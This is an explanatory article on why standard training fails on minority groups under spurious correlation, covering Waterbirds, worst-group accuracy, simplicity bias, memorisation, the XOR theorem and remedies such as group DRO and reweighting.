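# Standard training and its alternatives under spurious correlation, and why minority-group samples are scarce

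## What are empirical risk minimisation, spurious correlation and minority groups?

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, for instance "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. In supervised learning, people collect examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, now usually a neural network, until its outputs match those answers. The examples often contain patterns that their collectors did not have in mind. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can do very well on these photographs by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

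The link between pasture and "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training examples, but nobody has reason to expect it to hold everywhere the classifier is used. A network that relies on it can still pass an ordinary test if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, because cows on beaches are equally rare in both.

### Empirical risk minimisation

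Suppose there are n training samples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the discrepancy between the model's output f(xᵢ) and the label. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; neural networks usually train on a smoother loss that also penalises low confidence in the right label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or standard training, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over the samples:

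R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

A user wants a model with low expected loss under the distribution P that future inputs will come from. P is unknown, so training uses the average loss over the training samples instead. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, explains when this substitution is sound. He assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution and that the rule for labelling them is also fixed. He then shows that, with high probability, the true error rate of every model in a family is below its training error plus a margin. The margin shrinks as the number of samples grows relative to the family's capacity, which he measures by the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.

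The guarantee holds for any distribution P, as long as P is the same in training and in use. If nearly all cows in P stand on grass, the guarantee covers future photographs in which nearly all cows stand on grass. Practitioners commonly keep P the same for their tests by pooling their data, shuffling it, and splitting it into a training set and a test set. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and were shuffled so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of writers. The data a model is later used on has not been shuffled with its training data, so it may follow a different distribution.

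The source distribution is the one the labelled training data come from, and the target distribution is the one the model will be used on. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on a target that differs from the source.

### Core features, spurious features and environments

The core feature is the property that the label is meant to track, such as the animal in a picture. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, such as the landscape. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *DDB* (2025), a paper on rebalancing image datasets, uses a causal definition in which core features determine the correct label, while spurious ones correlate with it mainly because of peculiarities of the dataset. Its example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use for classifying hair as blond or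 non-blond. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also correlate with the label.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* defines a correlation as spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This cannot be literally true of the training data, because a spurious feature causes harm by predicting the training labels very well.

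Under that definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the model's intended use. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a medical example. In one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that detects drains can identify treated patients fairly well. But the classifier is meant to find the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet, and they have no drain to detect.

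One way to better support the judgement is to keep the data in separate environments, which are known subsets such as one hospital, country or year. The strength of the correlation differs between them. In the cow example, 80% of the cows in one environment might stand on green pasture and 90% in another. This difference is evidence that pasture is not what makes something a cow, and pooling the two sets would hide that difference.

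Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y have the same variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

- A least-squares prediction of Y from X₁ has the coefficient 1 in both environments.
- A prediction from X₂ has the coefficient σ²/(σ² + ½), which comes to 0.952 where σ² is 10 and 0.976 where it is 20.
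- With both variables available, X₂ gets a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), or 0.91 and 0.95, and X₁ gets almost nothing, because an effect with little noise is a closer guide to Y than a noisy cause is.

Minimising average error therefore favours X₂. Yet only the coefficient on X₁ alone stays the same across environments, and only that rule would still work if someone set X₂ to a million. Current work on text follows the same usage. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds its training environments by varying how strongly a spurious cue correlates with the label.

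### The Waterbirds dataset

Real photographs rarely come with a record of which features are spurious, so much of the research uses a dataset in which the experimenters created the correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made one such dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of an existing collection of outlined bird photographs and pasting them onto scenes from an existing collection of places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo forest and broadleaf forest). The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

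In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and they placed the remaining 5% of each the other way round. The paper gives the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest cell, 56. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, prints all four counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
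| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for forest and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land. Always predicting "landbird" would be right on 76.8%, so the background looks very informative when judged by accuracy alone.

The validation and test images have a different make-up. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 images for validation (used to choose settings such as the length of training) and 5,794 for the final test. In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds so that they would have enough of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The background rule is therefore right exactly half the time on the test set.

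They caution that in an ordinary application the validation set would be a random slice of the training data, with the same skew, so choosing good settings for the rare cases would be harder and noisier. In that respect, Waterbirds is easier than real applications. It is still in use, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests its method on it.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

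A group is the set of all samples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels and two backgrounds. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, has six groups. Each pair is labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", which tends to accompany contradiction in this collection.

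The majority groups in Waterbirds are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, where the background points to the wrong label.

"Minority" here means a rare combination of features, not necessarily a group of people. For example, the catalogue *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists no sensitive features for Waterbirds. In CelebA, where the samples do show people, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, although neither men nor blond people are rare in the dataset.

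Average accuracy conceals what happens in small groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy on data with the same proportions. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the same quantity as an error:

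worst-group error(f) = the maximum, over all groups g, of the share of samples in g that f labels wrongly

Worst-group accuracy is one minus the worst-group error. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The gap was smaller in the 2019 experiments, where a standard image network trained by ERM until it fitted the training set perfectly had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group test accuracy of 60.0%.

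Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% by measuring the accuracy in each group of the balanced test set and then weighting the groups by their shares of the training set. The figure therefore estimates how the network would do on new images with the same skew as the training set.

### Incomplete and complete correlation

In the published Waterbirds dataset, the background usually matches the type of bird, but in 240 images it does not. These exceptions are weak evidence against relying on the background, because a model that uses only the background cannot label them correctly, while one that recognises the birds can.

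Removing the 240 minority-group images leaves every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, so the correlation between bird and background is complete. Lee and colleagues built this version and called it Waterbirds-CC. Han and Zou illustrate the same situation in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* with a small training set whose four groups hold 10, 0, 0 and 8 images, which they compare with a set that has six in each group. Bird and background predict the label equally well in the first set, but in the second the background predicts it no better than chance.

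Lee and colleagues give a definition that makes the difference precise. For a given distribution and a small number ε, they take the set of all models whose expected loss is at most ε. With the error rate as the loss, the background rule has an expected loss of about 0.05 under the incomplete correlation, so the set excludes it once ε is smaller than that. Under the complete correlation its loss is zero, so both it and the rule that recognises birds remain in the set however small ε is. The data are then underspecified, meaning that several models fit them equally well but disagree on new inputs. More samples of the same kind would not help, because the two rules agree on all of them.

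### New mixtures and new inputs

A target distribution can contain the same groups as the source in different proportions, which Lee and colleagues call a subpopulation shift. For example, the target might have the same four groups as the training set, with the same kinds of image in each, but as many landbirds on water as on land. If p_g is the distribution of images within group g, the source and target are both weighted sums of the p_g, with different weights.

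Worst-group accuracy is especially useful here because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. A model with 60% accuracy on its worst group will be right at least 60% of the time whatever the group proportions, apart from sampling error.

That floor no longer holds when the inputs are new. A gull in a car park would be labelled a waterbird on land, but all the land in Waterbirds is forest, so a model's accuracy on gulls in front of bamboo implies little about its accuracy on gulls in front of parked cars. Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset that Lee and colleagues also used, is a realistic example. None of its 455,954 labelled training images come from the hospital that supplied the target images. Ye and colleagues call even performance across subpopulations within the data "group robustness" and performance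 on domains absent from training "domain generalisation".

Complete correlation shares features with both. The training set contains many waterbirds and many forests, but no waterbirds on land. Lee and colleagues treat this as a change of mixture, in which the minority groups have zero weight in the source and positive weight in the target. The floor under the mixtures still exists, but held-out source data can't be used to estimate it because they contain no minority samples either.

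## Why does standard training fail on minority groups?

Some failures occur because the spurious feature predicts the label better than the intended feature does, so a model that minimises average error should use it. This does not explain the failure on Waterbirds, where the bird determines the label in every image, yet a network trained by ERM still got 40% of the worst group wrong.

### When the core feature is imperfect

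Suppose two labels are equally common and a model sees two cues, each pointing to one of the labels. The core cue is right 90% of the time and the spurious cue 95%. Given the label, the errors of one cue are independent of the errors of the other. Four combinations are possible:

| Core cue | Spurious cue | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% |
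| wrong | wrong | 0.5% |

The two cues predict different labels for 14% of the samples, and the spurious cue is right in 68% of those cases (9.5/14). The predictor with the best average accuracy therefore follows the spurious cue in those cases. It scores 95% overall but 0% on the minority groups, where the spurious cue is wrong. Following the core cue would score 90% in every group, but ERM selects the spurious cue because its average accuracy is higher.

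The core cue still affects the model's confidence, which should be 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't. In log-odds, the core cue is worth ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 and the spurious cue ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. These values add when the cues agree and partly cancel when they disagree, but the spurious cue decides the prediction because its value is larger. The core cue would decide it only if the spurious cue were less reliable, which here means a minority share above 10% instead of 5%. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, a low-noise effect displaces a noisy cause in the same way.

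Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that this explanation fails when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. A rule based on the bird would then have the lowest possible average error, so something about the training procedure must lead the model to a different rule.

### Simplicity bias

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, computes the loss on a small random batch of samples and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that loss. Many parameter settings fit the same training set, and SGD tends to reach ones that compute simple functions. Researchers have often cited this simplicity bias to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the harm it can do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.

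One measure of a feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In the synthetic dataset LMS-5, each sample has 50 coordinates. On the first, positive samples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative samples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternate across five slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. Any single coordinate is enough to predict the label perfectly.

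Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by replacing some of them with values drawn at random from the whole dataset, which breaks their link with the label. The network's performance fell to chance when they randomised the first coordinate, but its outputs stayed essentially unchanged when they randomised all 49 others. Similarly, on images that stacked a handwritten zero or one on top of a photograph of a car or truck, the network relied on the digit and was insensitive to the vehicle.

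In another version, 10% of the samples fall in a band of the first coordinate where the two labels mix. The single cut can then reach only 95% accuracy, while the slabs still allow 100%, yet the networks relied only on the first coordinate. This is closer to the minority-group problem, because the networks learned a simple feature with exceptions when a perfect but more complex one was available. Combining several trained networks did not help, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed inputs.

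All of this evidence comes from datasets built so that the features are easy to separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used such semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have a simplicity bias. Counting linear pieces is easy for a coordinate, but it is less clear how to count them for a bird or a forest in a photograph.

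### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether ERM would still fail if the core features were simple and predicted the label perfectly. In their tasks, a linear boundary on the core features separates the labels. The spurious feature is either −B or +B. It matches the label with probability p and is otherwise unrelated to the core features.

They studied linear classifiers, starting with the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training sample. If some linear boundary separates the classes, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to this classifier as training continues indefinitely. Equivalently, among the classifiers that give every sample a margin (label times output) of at least 1, it is the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm.

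In the simplest case, the core feature is a single number equal to the label, +1 or −1. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature gives every sample a margin of 1. Putting weight on the spurious feature would lower the margin of the minority samples, and the core weight would have to grow to bring it back to 1. The max-margin classifier therefore does not use the spurious feature, even when p is 0.99.

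Real images vary within each class, which creates what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. They found on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that the weight norm needed to separate the classes grows with the number of training samples. They suspect, but haven't proved, that this happens because larger sets contain more rare and difficult samples. Let w_all be the smallest-norm weights on the core features that separate the whole training set, and w_min the smallest-norm weights that separate only the minority samples. Since the minority is small, w_min has a much smaller norm than w_all. A classifier can therefore keep its norm small by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority.

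With B = 1 and r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, their theorem bounds the weight on the spurious feature:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero. When r is 1/25, the lower bound on that weight is 0.6. Flipping the sign of a majority sample's spurious feature then lowers the sample's margin by at least 1.2, so a sample with a margin of 1 would be misclassified.

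The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a ResNet, a common type of image network. They drew a line on each CIFAR-10 image, and the line's colour correlated with the class in training but not in the test. The network's accuracy dropped by roughly 10 points or more. They attribute the drop to the same cause, because the ResNet also needed larger norms to fit more of the dataset.

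Statistical skew arises even where the max-margin classifier is harmless, because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all samples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the weights towards the average of label times input. For the single-number core feature that average is 1, and for the spurious feature it is (2p − 1)B, or 0.9 when p = 0.95 and B = 1. Later steps would have to remove the spurious weight, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. After training time t, the contribution of the spurious feature relative to that of the core features is at most of the order

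ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

and a matching lower bound also falls as 1/ln t. To halve a quantity that falls at this rate, training has to run for the square of the time.

To isolate this effect, they made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the proportions. Networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines.

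### Memorisation in large models

Giving a sample ten times the weight has much the same effect on a gradient step as including it ten times, so giving minority samples more weight should counteract a statistical skew. It would not remove a geometric skew, which depends on where the samples lie.

In their 2020 work on model size, Sagawa and colleagues tested weighting by dividing each sample's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that every group counted equally. They increased model size by widening a ResNet for CelebA and, for Waterbirds, by training a linear classifier on a growing number of random features computed from a fixed network's output.

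| Worst-group error with weighting | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training samples | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training samples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size while worst-group error became worse. Without weighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

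Their explanation is that a large model can memorise a sample by fitting it through incidental details that don't affect the model's predictions for other samples. They formalise this with a linear model that has one core feature, one spurious feature and many pure noise features. The core and spurious features are both noisy, but the core feature is much noisier. To memorise a sample, the model puts weight on that sample's particular noise, which increases the norm of the weights.

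- A model that uses the spurious feature only needs to memorise the minority samples, so its squared norm is at most a constant plus a term proportional to their number.
- A model that uses the core feature has to memorise every sample whose core value is misleading. These are a fixed fraction of the whole training set, so its squared norm is at least proportional to the total number of samples.

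If the majority is large enough, the solution that relies on the spurious feature has the smaller norm, and training converges to it. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a weighted model without noise features stays below one quarter. These conditions are extreme: at least 100 minority samples and 2,000 times as many majority samples. But in a simulation with 3,000 samples, 10% of them from the minority, the error also rose, from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for the largest. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

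Weighting the samples fails when a model can fit all of them, because the model converges to the same max-margin classifier whatever the weights are. Removing majority samples does change the classifier, because a model that uses the core rule then has fewer samples to memorise. A large network trained on CelebA with equal numbers from each group had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although balancing the groups left only 3.4% of the data.

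The core feature in this theory is noisy, so the result partly overlaps with the two-cue example. The result also shows that a weighted objective, which would correct the imbalance in a small model, can lose its effect in a large one.

Later work has looked for the memorised samples inside trained networks. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM and obtained these accuracies:

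| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

They then zeroed out up to three of the network's channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature map), choosing those with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups but by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, or 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable, so these channels seem to have mainly fit particular training images.

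You et al. conclude that memorisation by a few channels drives the imbalance between groups, but their accuracies suggest it plays a smaller role. Memorisation can account for the gap of about 12 points between training and test accuracy in the minority groups. But the network also misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in training, which it had evidently not memorised.

*FairDropout* (2025) also found that switching off fewer neurons is enough to flip the prediction on a minority sample. Dropping the neurons most critical to such a sample improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that the difference can still be detected at the end of training, because perturbation flips the predictions on memorised samples. Using this signal to rebalance Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared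 with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives, for a simplified data model, how quickly each sample's margin changes during training. Margin growth always slows down for majority samples, but it can speed up or slow down for a minority sample, depending on whether the sample's spurious or core component contributes more.

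### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a network can end up relying entirely on the spurious feature even without memorisation. They draw a fresh batch at every training step, so the network never sees the same samples repeatedly, as memorisation requires.

Each input in the model consists of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Together x₁ and x₂ determine the label, but neither alone helps predict it. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the minority share. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random.

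The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. SGD trains both layers with the logistic loss and a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases:

- Phase Ia lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps. The neurons start with random weights. By the end of the phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ has the same sign as its output weight, so every neuron pushes the prediction towards x₃.
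- Phase Ib lasts about log log d/η steps. The weights on x₃ grow exponentially. The XOR component can also grow exponentially, but the constant part of its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so it barely gets going. By the end, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost all inputs.
- Phase II takes up most of the training time. The weights on x₃ keep growing, but more slowly, and their size now actively suppresses the XOR component.

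The loss causes this suppression. By now the margins are close to +γ on majority samples and −γ on minority samples, where γ is the average size of the margins. A sample that the network labels correctly and confidently contributes a gradient roughly proportional to e^(−γ). Most samples are like this, so little gradient is left for learning XOR.

Their theorem shows that after about log d/η steps, with high probability, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for a constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples used would be enough to learn XOR if x₃ were absent.

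The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, and the reason lies in how the weight on x₃ changes in Phase II. Each step changes it by approximately

η · w_sp · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

For large γ, 1 − ψ(γ) is about e^(−γ), so the weight grows only while e^(−γ) is larger than λ. By the end of Phase II, γ has reached about log log d, which makes e^(−γ) about 1/log d. If λ were larger than this, the minority samples would halt the growth sooner. Phase I doesn't require such a small λ and proceeds the same way when λ is constant.

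This result holds in a limit, so it gives no threshold to compare with, say, the 5% in Waterbirds. It depends on the minority's small share of the data, not on a small number of minority samples. Each batch must contain far more than d·log⁶d samples, so if λ were 1/log²d, every batch would still have well over d·log⁴d from the minority.

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR when the minority share is constant. Their simulations used d = 100 and 5,000 samples per batch. In a run with a 10% minority share, the XOR component remained suppressed. With large enough shares, the weight on x₃ grew, overshot and then declined, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. Some neurons came to represent XOR and others the spurious feature. The network never fully lost the spurious feature, but it eventually classified both groups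 perfectly.

They also analyse an idealised single neuron. Without XOR, its margin settles at γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for λ = 5% is 2.9, the log-odds of the spurious cue in the two-cue example. From there the XOR component grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. The time it needs to overtake the spurious one depends strongly on λ, as these values from their formula show for a starting size of 0.01:

| Minority share λ | Growth rate | Time to overtake (steps × η) |
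|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

A full analysis of a whole network with a constant share remains open.

### The effect of the learning rate

The influence of minority samples on the parameters also depends on how confident the network is in its mistakes. Suppose 5% of samples belong to the minority and the network follows the spurious feature with the same confidence on every sample. When the margin is +1 on majority samples and −1 on minority samples, the minority contributes 18% of the total logistic loss. At +5 and −5, it contributes more than 97%, because the loss on the majority is close to zero.

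Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, propose that large learning rates reduce a network's reliance on spurious features because large steps quickly make its outputs bigger. The network becomes confidently wrong on minority samples while it still relies on the spurious feature, so those samples dominate the gradient and push it away from that feature. With small steps this pressure is missing, and the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions.

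Barsbey and colleagues trained several kinds of network on synthetic and real images, mostly until the network fitted every training sample. Raising the learning rate improved accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training broke down. Across datasets, this accuracy also correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority samples during training. This supports the proposed mechanism, although they say they do not have a complete explanation.

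### Would more data of the same kind help?

Collecting more samples from the same source does not change the minority share. If the core feature is imperfect, the extra samples only bring the model closer to the predictor that is best on average, which in the two-cue example gets every minority sample wrong.

More data is less certain to help with simplicity bias. It cannot help if the simple feature always matches the label, and Shah and colleagues found that the bias can persist even when there are exceptions. Changing the proportions of the groups may not be enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm a group even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if that group's samples are more complex for the model.

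The bound on statistical skew depends on p and training time, but not on the number of samples. A larger dataset would therefore help only if it led to longer training, and even then the skew would shrink very slowly. Geometric skew depends on the ratio of two norms. If the norm grows as a fixed power of the number of samples, doubling the dataset doubles both groups and leaves the ratio unchanged. The skew would fade only if the norm stopped growing, for instance because the data already contained every kind of difficult sample.

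Memorisation becomes harder as the dataset grows relative to the model. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, models too small to fit every sample had much lower worst-group error, but only when the samples were weighted. Standard training doesn't weight samples, so more data alone would not be enough to fix it.

The XOR model with a constant minority share is the most favourable case. Every step uses new samples, so more data means more training, and in simulations with large enough minority shares this was enough to learn the core feature. When the share shrinks faster than 1/log d, the theorem shows that the network does not learn XOR by the end of the training time covered, even with very small initial weights and batches larger by a power of d.

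## What can be done when the training data contain some minority samples?

The 240 minority images in the Waterbirds training set have little influence on the average loss. Most alternatives to standard training give such samples more influence. Some of these methods need a group label for every training sample, some need group labels for a smaller validation set, and others need a record of the environment each sample came from. A few recent methods need none of these.

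### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires a group label for every training sample. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model does worst on:

minimise over f: the maximum, over all groups g, of L_g(f)

Here L_g(f) is the average loss over the training samples in group g. Minimising the largest of these losses prepares the model for the worst possible change in the group proportions, since no mixture of the groups can have a higher loss than the worst group alone. The model doesn't take the group label as an input, so the label isn't needed after training.

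Sagawa and colleagues optimise this objective by keeping a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step they apply a multiplicative rule, exponentiated gradient, which raises the weights of groups with a high loss:

new q_g = q_g · exp(η L_g) / [sum over all groups h of q_h · exp(η L_h)]

The number η sets how fast the group weights q_g change. A gradient step on the model's parameters then lowers the weighted loss, the sum of q_g L_g over the groups, and the cycle repeats.

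Suppose that partway through training on Waterbirds the groups have the invented losses below, all four weights are 0.25, and η is 0.5.

| Group | Share of training set | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.157 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.272 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.406 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.165 |

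The old weights are equal, so each new weight is the group's factor divided by the sum of the factors, 6.70. Waterbirds on land get 2.72/6.70 = 0.406. Standard training would weight each group by its share of the samples, so waterbirds on land would get 0.012 and the average loss would be only 0.19. If the losses stayed the same for nine more updates, this group's weight would reach 0.98. Normally the model improves on these images before then, so their loss falls and weight shifts to another group.

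This objective makes little difference to a network that can fit every training sample, because a model with zero loss on every sample minimises the worst-group loss as well as the average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point in 2019, group DRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it had 41.1%, the same as ERM. Stopping the training early raised group DRO to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while ERM fell to 6.7% and 25.0%. A penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, had a similar effect. Both changes keep the network from fitting every training sample, so the objective determines which groups its errors fall on.

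Models also generalise worse on small groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.134 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so group DRO gives the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone.

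### Fixed weights and subsampling

A simpler way to use the same labels is to set the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. With n samples and four groups, each sample in group g gets the weight n/(4n_g), where n_g is the number of samples in that group. On Waterbirds, the weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Drawing each training batch with equal numbers from every group has much the same effect. Subsampling instead discards images until every group is the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, or 4.7% of the training set.

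Weighting the groups equally removes the correlation between background and label, because each background then appears with each label equally often. In the two-cue example, the best predictor for the balanced data therefore follows the core cue, which lowers average accuracy on the original data from 95% to 90%. When the core feature is imperfect, treating the groups equally is expected to reduce average accuracy somewhat.

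Weighting can lose its effect in a network large enough to memorise its training set, as the experiments on model size showed. In moderately trained networks it sometimes does as well as group DRO. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with batches that sampled every group equally often. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with group DRO and 86.8% with balanced batches, against 40.1% with ERM. But on a nine-group version of MultiNLI, balanced batches reached only 67.0%, below ERM's 70.8% and well below group DRO's 77.9%. Fixed weights do not depend on how hard each group is, which may explain the difference.

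### When the groups do not match the test

Group labels help only if they separate the cases that matter at test time. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a label Y and a spurious feature S, both of which are 0 or 1. The training data come in two groups of equal size:

| | Share with Y = 1 when S = 0 | Share with Y = 1 when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

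Let q be the weight on group 1, and suppose both values of S are equally common in each group. In the weighted data, the share of samples with Y = 1 is 0.5q when S = 0 and 0.5 + 0.5q when S = 1, a gap of 50 percentage points for any q. Weighting these two groups cannot remove the correlation, because a group's weight applies to both its useful and its misleading samples.

They built the same conflict into CelebA by putting all 1,387 blond men into a group with 48,749 dark-haired women, 1,387 dark-haired men and no blond women. Even with all the weight on that group, blond men would be only 2.7% of the weighted data. The test still measured accuracy on the four usual groups:

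| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Training groups match the test | Training groups do not match |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (uses no groups) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Equal-frequency batches | 86.8% | 44.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.1% | 42.9% |

Zhou and colleagues designed this division to be difficult, so it shows how badly group DRO can fail but not how often. They also ran a more ordinary test on tweets labelled abusive, hateful, spam or normal, where the spurious feature is the writer's dialect. Group DRO reached 56.0% with groups defined by both label and dialect. With eight groups produced by automatically clustering the sentences, it reached 32.8%, slightly below ERM's 34.3%.

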